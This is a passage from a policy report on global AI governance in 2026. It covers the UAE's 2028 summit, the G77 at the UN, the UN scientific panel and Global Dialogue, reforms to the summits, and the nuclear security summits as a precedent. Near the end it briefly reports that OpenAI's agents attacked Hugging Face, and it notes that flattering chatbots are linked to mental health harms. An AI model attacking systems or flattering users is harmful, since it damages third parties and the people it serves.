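Supporters of this claim can point out that the UAE belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica, and that it endorsed the Paris statement alongside China. Soliman argues that the UAE can "operate across geopolitical fault lines without being captured by any one of them".

These memberships show that the UAE is welcome in many meetings, not that it helps the other participants agree. No Gulf state is known to have had a part in the AI dialogue between the United States and China, or in Trump's talks with Xi in Shenzhen. China supported the broad summit texts at Bletchley and in Paris, and both the United States and China endorsed India's, although no Gulf state hosted any of these summits.

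The war makes it harder to argue that the UAE can act as a go-between. Iran joined WAICO and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but by the summer of 2026 Emirati aircraft had bombed the country. Oman has often carried messages between Washington and Tehran and may be more plausible in that role, although it has played little part in the summits. The UAE is best placed to bring together parties that already want to meet, such as African ministers and American cloud companies.

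### Do they extend American influence?

The evidence for this claim is much better. American officials openly say they want other countries to depend on American systems, and the chip agreements make those systems central to the Gulf's plans. Gulf investment can then spread them to other countries. If a Kenyan ministry ran its services in the data centre that G42 and Microsoft proposed, it would rely on an American cloud and probably on chips subject to American export law, even though Kenya has joined WAICO.

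The UAE does not always follow American policy at summits. It signed the Paris statement, which the United States rejected. The statement is voluntary and commits the UAE to little, so signing it shows independence in diplomacy more than in technology.

Gulf investment in the Trump family's business also gives other governments reason to doubt whether security alone decides who gets US chips. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42, and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said the chip decision smelled like "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told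 Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. The timing doesn't prove that the investment influenced the decision, and the war is another possible explanation.

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, raises a different objection, that being a good partner against Iran does not show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure. The decision may also irritate other partners. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, but the United States imposed chip licences on it four months after dropping them for G42. A government that compares the two cases could conclude that military help counts for more than joining an AI partnership.

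### Is hosting about prestige and business?

The Gulf states take part in AI summits partly to raise their own status and attract investment, and they are fairly open about this. WAM presented the 2028 summit as reinforcing the UAE's position as "a global hub for advanced technology". Saudi Arabia used the New Delhi summit to announce that it had joined the Global Partnership on AI, which Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Concludes Landmark Participation in India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) called a landmark achievement. France and India also used their summits to attract investment, so the commercial motive isn't unique to the Gulf. But government and business overlap more in the UAE, where Sheikh Tahnoon holds senior posts in both.

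COP28, the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, is the best precedent. Sultan Al Jaber, who ran both the conference and the state oil company, got almost 200 governments to accept a call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels". The BBC had earlier published leaked briefing notes that listed oil and gas business to raise with visiting governments. Al Jaber denied using them. The UAE showed that it could produce an agreement few had expected, but the leaked notes illustrate why an independent check on the host is useful.

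### What could the UAE change in 2028?

Like earlier hosts, the UAE will control the guest list and the first draft of any declaration. It could invite Iran, which would seriously test its promise to build bridges. It could also resume the work on severe risks that the hosts in Paris and New Delhi left out, particularly if the Geneva summit produces a declaration it can build on. This would fit the UAE's foreign policy on AI, which already supports international rules against harmful uses.

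The UAE could take some useful steps without negotiation. Before asking foreign companies for new promises, it could make sure its Technology Innovation Institute has published the safety framework the institute promised at Seoul. It could also reserve computing time in Abu Dhabi for researchers from poorer countries, or contribute to the $3 billion fund that the UN secretary-general proposed in New Delhi. That $3 billion is about a tenth of the lower cost estimate for the UAE's campus in France.

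The UAE cannot make the United States accept an international regulator or make China open its models to foreign testers. Pressing Washington hard would also be risky, because the Commerce Department can tighten the chip rules again. American voters will choose a new president in November 2028, so a promise from the outgoing administration might last only a few months.

Critics of the host would have less protection than at COP28. The United Nations ran the main conference site in Dubai and allowed small protests there under its own rules. No such organisation runs the AI summits, so campaigners would depend on the Emirati government for visas, accreditation and permission to protest.

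## How do developing countries and regional groups shape what is agreed?

Developing countries have the most influence over AI texts at the United Nations, where they hold most of the votes and usually negotiate together. In 2025 they probably won a reference to computing power and skills in the resolution that created the UN Global Dialogue, but no money for either. At the AI summits their influence depends much more on the host, which chooses the guests and writes the first draft of the text.

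### What do they ask for?

The largest bloc is the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 developing countries founded in 1964. It now has more than 130 members, ranging from Mozambique to Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and usually makes joint statements with China. One member speaks for the whole group, as Iraq did in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026.

Suppose Mozambique's health ministry wants a phone service that answers questions about malaria in Makhuwa, the country's most common first language. The ministry needs recordings and texts in Makhuwa, engineers who can adapt a model, chips to run it, and officials who can test whether the advice is safe. If other countries have already agreed on the rules for such systems, Mozambique will also want a vote on them.

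At the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation instead of a series of isolated training courses, with voluntary financing, technology transfer and fair access to data. It also asked for "policy space", meaning each government's freedom to choose its own rules. China's place in these statements is a little awkward because the group complains that computing power is highly concentrated, and China has the second-largest share of it.

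The African Union (AU), whose 55 members cover the whole continent, set out its own programme in July 2024. Its Continental AI Strategy calls for African datasets, work in local languages, skills and computing infrastructure. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, 20 times the size of the global fund that the UN secretary-general later suggested in New Delhi.

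ASEAN has focused on making its members' rules compatible through its voluntary AI guide. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, also proposed a regional network on AI safety.

The African Union (AU) and ASEAN have little formal role at the AI summits. The African Union Commission, the AU's executive body, signed the Paris statement but no other summit text, and ASEAN has not endorsed any as an organisation. Their members sign individually and often make different choices.

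### How computing power entered a UN resolution

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement in which they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. They then spent about eight months negotiating the details. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and Kenya negotiated for the G77. The passage on capacity changed in four steps:

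1. On 4 June 2025, negotiators received the second revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). It listed "capacity gaps" as a subject for the Dialogue, without any detail.
2. By 17 June the G77 and China had said that they could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). They wanted institutions that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.
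3. A week later, the next United Nations draft included helping developing countries to use AI and to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills". It also added open AI models as a subject, and a paragraph on how UN agencies could help.
4. On 26 August the General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote and kept the new line word for word.

The Group of 77 (G77) is the most likely source of the line, because it told the Assembly on the day of adoption that capacity-building came "first and foremost" among its priorities. The timing does not prove that the G77 wrote it, since other delegations could have asked for it too.

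The UN General Assembly's final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), makes computing and skills subjects for governments to discuss, but does not require anyone to supply chips to countries such as Mozambique. UN officials have to support the panel and the Dialogue from existing budgets, and the Assembly only encourages donors to contribute.

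The bloc lost several other arguments. The table compares the resolution with what the Group of 77 (2025) and its Iraqi spokesman requested in February and March of that year.

| What the G77 wanted | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| Strong provisions on capacity-building | A subject for discussion, and encouragement for UN agencies to help |
| Government representatives at the head of the scientific panel | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity |
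| Power for the panel to commission new studies | Reviews of existing research |
| Fellowships or training through the panel | Nothing specific |
| A separate track of the Dialogue for governments | A segment for governments within a shared meeting |
| A Dialogue that does not move every year | Meetings that alternate between Geneva and New York |

On the last demand, the Group of 77 (2025) argued that changing the location would make it harder for developing countries to take part. A small foreign ministry may have one diplomat in New York who follows technology, and none in Geneva.

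The bloc's biggest defeat was over control of the panel. It wanted governments to approve the main summaries of the panel's reports line by line, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A government can't easily disown a finding it has approved, but the process is slow, and any delegation can fight over a sentence it dislikes. AI changes within months, so an expert panel was probably the better choice.

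Limiting the panel to existing research may do more harm. If nobody has studied how well AI reads X-rays in rural Malawi, the panel has no such research to review, and it will base its conclusions about health care on studies from richer places.

### The vote on the scientific panel

The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The secretary-general recommended a list, which the General Assembly considered in February 2026.

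The United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members, although it had let the resolution itself pass by consensus six months earlier. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

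WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted for the panel. Ukraine supported it but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to a large state-owned bank. Britain, which had a more general concern about trust, urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements.

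The result isolated the United States but did it very little harm. The panel cannot require a company in California to hand over test results, and a two-thirds majority in the Assembly would not give it that power.

The panel's first work, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July, with a full report due in 2027. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, pick out several findings:

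- Among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, the United States has about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%.
- The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind.
- Chatbots that flatter their users have links to severe mental health harms.
- Countries differ in their capacity to influence and govern AI as well as in their access to it.

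The report gave the G77 independent scientific support for a complaint it had been making for years, and a few days later the group told the Dialogue that the report confirmed many of its concerns. But the co-chairs made no recommendations, because they feared that doing so would politicise the evidence. The finding on computing power therefore supports a Kenyan request for shared chips, but it would equally support an American argument that poorer countries should buy from the companies that have them.

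### What happened at the UN Global Dialogue?

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries, perhaps because it counted individual participants' countries as well as official delegations. Either way, far more governments attended than at Bletchley. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

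Organisers of the UN Global Dialogue spent six months consulting governments, companies, universities and campaigners, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

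The ranking in ITU's announcement does not show that governments are indifferent to safety. It gives no percentages, so the gap between the priorities may be small, and the people who answer a UN consultation are not a representative sample. The two priorities also overlap, because a regulator without engineers cannot check whether a hospital's AI system is safe.

Some groups in developing countries also disagree with their governments. In the Global South Alliance's submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), civil society organisations asked for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no government should accept because they endanger human rights and democracy. A ministry that wants to buy face-recognition cameras could welcome more training but strongly oppose such red lines.

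The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. Because the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, it does not commit any government.

Some of the developing countries' language appears in the co-chairs' text. The co-chairs wrote of building "capacity, not access alone", as quoted in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by the UN's technology office (ODET). The G77 had made nearly the same point in its speech, but the scientific panel had also made it a week earlier, so the co-chairs may have taken it from the panel.

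The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva AI summit. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, where the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the Dialogue. No date has been set for a third meeting, though the panel's members serve until February 2029.

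### Who has joined what?

The table covers the main text from each AI summit (for Seoul, the ministers' statement) and three other groups or treaties. For WAICO, "Yes" means the country has signed the agreement.

| State or organisation | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi | WAICO | Pax Silica | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Signed |
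| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Signed |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Ratified |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Qatar | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
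| Costa Rica | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cuba | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ASEAN | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

No country or bloc in the table has joined all seven initiatives. The EU comes closest, with six. India and the UAE have endorsed all four summit texts and joined the American-led group, but neither has joined WAICO or the European treaty.

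Governments do not have to choose between China and the United States when they join WAICO or Pax Silica. Every country in the table that has joined one has stayed out of the other, but Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

Regional groups have split between WAICO and Pax Silica. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore helped found Pax Silica. ASEAN works by consensus, so it would struggle to take a common position on either. In Latin America, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June, and Brazil and three others signed up to WAICO in July.

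Africa has leaned more clearly towards WAICO. Of the organisation's 37 known signatories, 13 are African, although some participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought it had few African members. Nigeria, which has Africa's largest population, has not joined either group. It endorsed the first three summit texts but not the fourth, so it is hard to describe it as either absent or aligned.

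The table leaves out the states that have participated least. More than 100 of the UN's 193 members did not endorse even the New Delhi Declaration, the summit text with the most supporters. For many of them, the UN Global Dialogue was probably the first international AI meeting where they could speak.

### Why wide agreements ask for little

The New Delhi Declaration and the Council of Europe convention show the trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it commits them to do. Cuba and Costa Rica both endorsed the declaration in February 2026, and neither had to change a law or spend anything. Within five months, one had joined China's organisation and the other America's group, which suggests that the declaration had settled little between them.

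The convention would create legal duties, and only the EU has ratified it. Costa Rica helped negotiate it but has not signed. The treaty's origin is an obstacle for developing countries, as are its duties, because it comes from a European organisation and no African government helped to write it. A developing country could accept the same duties more readily in a treaty it had helped to write.

The UN resolution shows how negotiators can trade a clear outcome for broad agreement. Under the draft of 17 July 2025, governments would have negotiated a declaration on AI governance that companies and campaigners could also endorse. By 26 August, negotiators had replaced the declaration with consultations on "common understandings". The G77 had wanted a clear outcome for the Dialogue, so not all its members got what they asked for, but every government could accept the final text.

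Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the agreement's purpose. Capacity-building needs wide membership because the countries that need help have to take part. A limit on dangerous models would need only the few countries whose companies can build them, and another 100 signatories would add legitimacy but not much safety.

### Who was left off the AI for Good Global Commission?

On 2 July 2026, Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, Salesforce's chief executive Marc Benioff and ITU's secretary-general Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include the leaders of Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The American and Chinese governments are not members.

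The commission gives a country such as Togo a regular seat beside the companies that sell chips and cloud services, which the AI summits rarely do, but it has no seats for civil society or academics. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes an open letter to Bogdan-Martin warning that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued that local organisations are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. For example, a local charity would probably know before the president or Microsoft if a welfare system in Lagos wrongly cut off disabled claimants.

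ITU presents the commission as a practical body that will expand access to AI, build trust and help the 2.2 billion people still offline. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If he is right, it makes sense to work directly with the companies that could provide the technology. The commission cannot write rules. Campaigners could speak at the Dialogue that week.

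These are good reasons to include executives, but they do not explain why the commission has no members from civil society. Adding a few would hardly slow down a body of 44 people that only makes recommendations. They would also help the commission check its own results. The commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access, and about a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

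## Do the summits work, and what could replace or repair them?

The AI summits have created useful institutions and spread ideas between governments, but they have produced no binding rules and have done only a little to keep the United States and China talking. Critics and defenders often disagree because they judge the summits by different standards, so both can be right when critics point to the lack of binding rules and defenders point to the International AI Safety Report.

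### Rules, institutions, ideas and rivals

The summits are least effective as a source of rules. No summit text binds a government, and companies have only partly kept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It is reasonable to ask whether commitments were kept, because Velasco and colleagues count "concrete commitments" among the summits' successes. They would still call it unfair to judge the series as a source of rules, because they describe it as a forum for dialogue without authority to take decisions. The summits' best contribution to rules is indirect, through the EU's code of practice.

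The summits do much better at creating institutions. The scientific report and the network of AI safety institutes have survived several changes of host and the arrival of an American government that dislikes international bodies. But both date from the first two summits, and the New Delhi initiatives, which have no budget, are much less likely to last.

The summits also spread ideas, such as Britain's testing institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote after Bletchley that the relationships and trust built there were arguably as important as the commitments. Many of the digital ministers were the first in their countries to hold such a post, so they had few contacts abroad. But summits can easily get too much credit. Japan, for example, had started the work behind the G7's code of conduct before Britain announced the Bletchley summit.

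The summits have a mixed record of bringing rivals together. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh commends Britain and France for bringing both the United States and China to their summits. The United States and China also both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but they arranged their own AI dialogue in 2026 without using a summit.

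The Paris summit also showed how hard it is to keep a major power involved. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted the Paris statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. The final text left out existential risk but mentioned the other two, and the United States did not sign.

### Are the meetings too crowded?

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) appeared on 18 February, during the New Delhi summit. It called the summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and predicted that it would not produce a meaningful agreement on governance. The declaration published three days later contained no such agreement.

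Its alternative is "splintering to scale", in which experts or regional groups develop a solution in a small meeting, test it, and take it to a large summit only once it has support. For example, a dozen testing institutes could agree on a standard form for reporting AI accidents and use it for a year. Governments at the next summit could then adopt a form that already worked instead of negotiating one from scratch.

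This argument has a gap, because Chatham House also says that many international efforts are non-starters without the United States and China, and a workshop in Singapore can't make either of them cooperate. Its best answer is that a crisis might change their minds, and governments will then need proposals that are ready to use. That is a good reason to prepare in small groups, but someone still has to hold the large meeting afterwards. Chatham House accepts that an imperfect summit is better than none.

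Leaders at small meetings can also avoid the subject. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies joined the leaders for a working lunch. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' nine declarations included protections for children who use AI, but none mentioned the G7's own Hiroshima Process for AI developers.

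Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises the host's priorities more than the size of the meeting. He writes that participants in Paris had to hold sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city because the organisers had little interest in these topics.

### Five repairs and who would resist them

Velasco and colleagues proposed reforms to the summit series in February 2025. Henry de Zoete, one of the lead authors, had run Britain's preparations for Bletchley as the prime minister's AI adviser, and another co-author works at Google DeepMind, so some of the authors have an interest in keeping the series going. The table combines the drawbacks that Velasco and colleagues identify with likely opponents, inferred from how governments and companies have behaved.

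| Reform | How it would work | Main cost | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | One summit a year, an interim meeting for ministers and experts, and a host chosen two years ahead | More travel and preparation, which is hardest for small governments | Hosts that want to choose their own dates |
| Narrower agenda | Political declarations concentrate on the most capable AI systems | Most countries have less reason to attend | Developing countries, and hosts seeking investment |
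| Small secretariat | A few permanent staff work alongside the host's team | Salaries, and a dispute over who employs the staff | The United States, and hosts that want full control |
| Separate tracks | A core group handles advanced AI, while a wider group discusses public benefits | Two classes of participant | Countries outside the core group |
| Tracking promises | The interim meeting reviews what governments and companies have done | Little money, but some embarrassment | Anyone who has missed a deadline |

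The core group would be the hardest part to agree on. The proposed members are 15 countries and the EU, chosen for their AI industries, expertise or regulation. The list includes China, India, Singapore and the UAE, but no country from Africa or Latin America. Only core members could bid to host a summit or vote on the bids. Switzerland is not on the list, so under these rules it could not have offered to host the Geneva summit.

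Leading AI companies would also join the core group, perhaps only as observers. They would bring technical knowledge, but they would also sit in the group that reviews their own promises. Governments could reduce this conflict of interest by asking the companies to leave during those reviews.

A secretariat would be cheaper, but if the OECD employed its staff, China would have reason to distrust them because it isn't an OECD member. A new organisation would avoid this problem, but Brookings notes that the Trump administration rejects new international governance bodies. Three consecutive hosts could instead share the work, an arrangement diplomats call a troika. India, Switzerland and the UAE could form one now without a treaty or anyone else's permission. They would have to agree on a plan covering several summits, which would leave each host less free to change the agenda.

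Governments have already adopted a little of this. At New Delhi they named Switzerland as host for 2027 and the UAE for 2028, which gave the UAE about two years to prepare. Tracking promises would be the easiest next step. Partnership on AI has offered to do it and has planned regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. Its help would be useful, but AI companies are among its partners, and it cannot require a government to answer questions.

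Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees with combining everything in one series. He thinks putting severe risks back beside economic growth and inclusion would increase tensions between the groups that care about each, and produce weak texts on all three topics. He wants a separate process for frontier AI security. Separate tracks within the summits would be quicker to try, since the next host could add one to its programme, but a separate process would be safer in the long run because an uninterested host could not drop it.

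### What could replace the summits?

Moving the summits into the UN process would end the disputes over guest lists, because every country could attend. But the UN Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, and the United States considers it an overreach. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in July 2026 in which participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open model. One speaker thought the UN could work best by coordinating bodies that already exist. This supports coordinating the summits with the UN process more than merging them. Velasco and colleagues similarly recommend aligning the two schedules and sharing information.

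A small group of frontier AI states would be better suited to agree on limits for dangerous models, since few countries have companies that can build them. Ó hÉigeartaigh would begin by having British and American institutes test models together, then bring in allies, with Singapore possibly acting as an intermediary with China. He thought the United States would accept this more easily than broad regulation because it would affect only the most advanced developers.

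He also suggested in 2025 that a major AI security incident might make governments take the risks more seriously. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and two months later the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The timing fits his suggestion but does not prove the attack caused the agreement. The disadvantage of such a small group is that an American or Chinese model could launch a cyberattack on a hospital in Kenya, while Kenya would have no say in the rules meant to prevent such attacks.

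Scientist-led meetings are cheaper and can continue when governments are barely speaking. For example, American and Chinese researchers agreed on safety priorities in Singapore in 2025. Chatham House argues that such work can make a subject less political and build trust in its findings. But scientists cannot commit their governments to anything, and politics can still affect the outcome, as it did when the United States declined to back the 2026 safety report. Scientific agreement also takes time, and the UN's scientific panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

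Companies can reach agreements fastest among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety information and good practice. Such cooperation works best when every company benefits, such as when one discovers a new way to get past safeguards that its rivals also use. It works much less well for a costly promise like delaying a release, since the companies could agree on a weak standard and competition law limits how closely they can coordinate. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the companies kept such a promise. Participants in the July discussion complained that they could learn little about how laboratories reduce risks internally beyond what the companies choose to publish.

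Most of these options would work better alongside the summits than in place of them. Scientists and companies can propose a system for reporting accidents, but only governments can require everyone to use it.

### Can voluntary pledges count? The nuclear security summits

Barack Obama started the nuclear security summits in 2010 to stop terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met four times, for the last time in 2016. Their joint declarations were as cautious as those of the AI summits, but they also had a method for turning general aims into specific promises:

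1. Each government could bring a national pledge, called a "house gift", such as converting a research reactor to fuel that is unsuitable for weapons.
2. From 2012, groups of governments could also make joint pledges, called "gift baskets".
3. At the next summit, usually two years later, governments reported what they had done, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* explains.
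4. Non-profit organisations checked the pledges and published the results.

Governments had completed about 60% of their national pledges from the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit after one year (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2015) and about 80% by March 2012 (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012, *The Nuclear Security Summit*). AI companies did somewhat worse, since 60% of the signatories had published a safety framework about 19 months after the Seoul summit. The comparison slightly favours the nuclear summits because each government chose its own pledge and could pick an easy one.

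The later totals also need caution. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counts more than 935 commitments by 53 countries, while *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) gives nearly 300 national commitments and nearly 50 joint ones, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a pledge. The physical results are more convincing. At least eight participating countries eliminated their stocks of weapons-usable material during those years. Ratifications of an important amendment on protecting nuclear material also rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, enough to bring it into force.

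Tobey, who worked on nuclear security in the previous administration, says many projects were already under way but lacked final approval. Officials wanted their leader to have something to announce, so a summit gave them a deadline. The summits therefore did more to speed up this work than to start it.

He also identifies the main reason to be careful with the comparison. A country that guards its uranium better becomes safer even if its neighbours do nothing, and it loses little by acting first. An AI company that delays a powerful model may lose customers to a rival, which is why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The nuclear method is therefore likely to work for promises that do little to weaken a company against its rivals, such as reporting accidents, training testers or protecting model weights from theft, but much less likely to make a company stop.

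In a 2014 gift basket, 35 countries promised to put the intent of voluntary international guidance on nuclear security into their own regulations, and China and India later joined them. Governments could go further on AI by making a similar joint pledge in Geneva to require their AI companies to publish safety frameworks, then reporting on it at the 2028 summit. Countries that didn't want to join could stay out without blocking the others.

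This method also partly answers the complaint that summits are too crowded. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* argues that the summit became too big for intimate policy discussions when it grew from 25 to 50 countries. But the extra countries could do little harm to the voluntary pledges, which did not require everyone to agree. An AI summit that is too crowded for writing rules may still be a good place to collect pledges with deadlines.

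The nuclear summits are also a warning about what happens when leaders stop meeting. Russia boycotted the last one, and other governments had grown tired of the process. Less than two years later, Laura Holgate, who had prepared the summits for the United States, wrote in the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. American diplomats had tried to get governments to keep making pledges at meetings of the UN's nuclear agency, with little success.

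Neakrase (2020), of the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported that improvements in nuclear security had slowed significantly since 2018 and linked the slowdown to the end of the summits. The organisation's next index, NTI (2023), found that security was getting worse for the first time. The pandemic and worsening relations between the major powers may explain part of this decline. The most durable results were those that were hard to reverse, such as shipping uranium out of a country for good, whereas an AI company can rewrite its safety framework far more easily.
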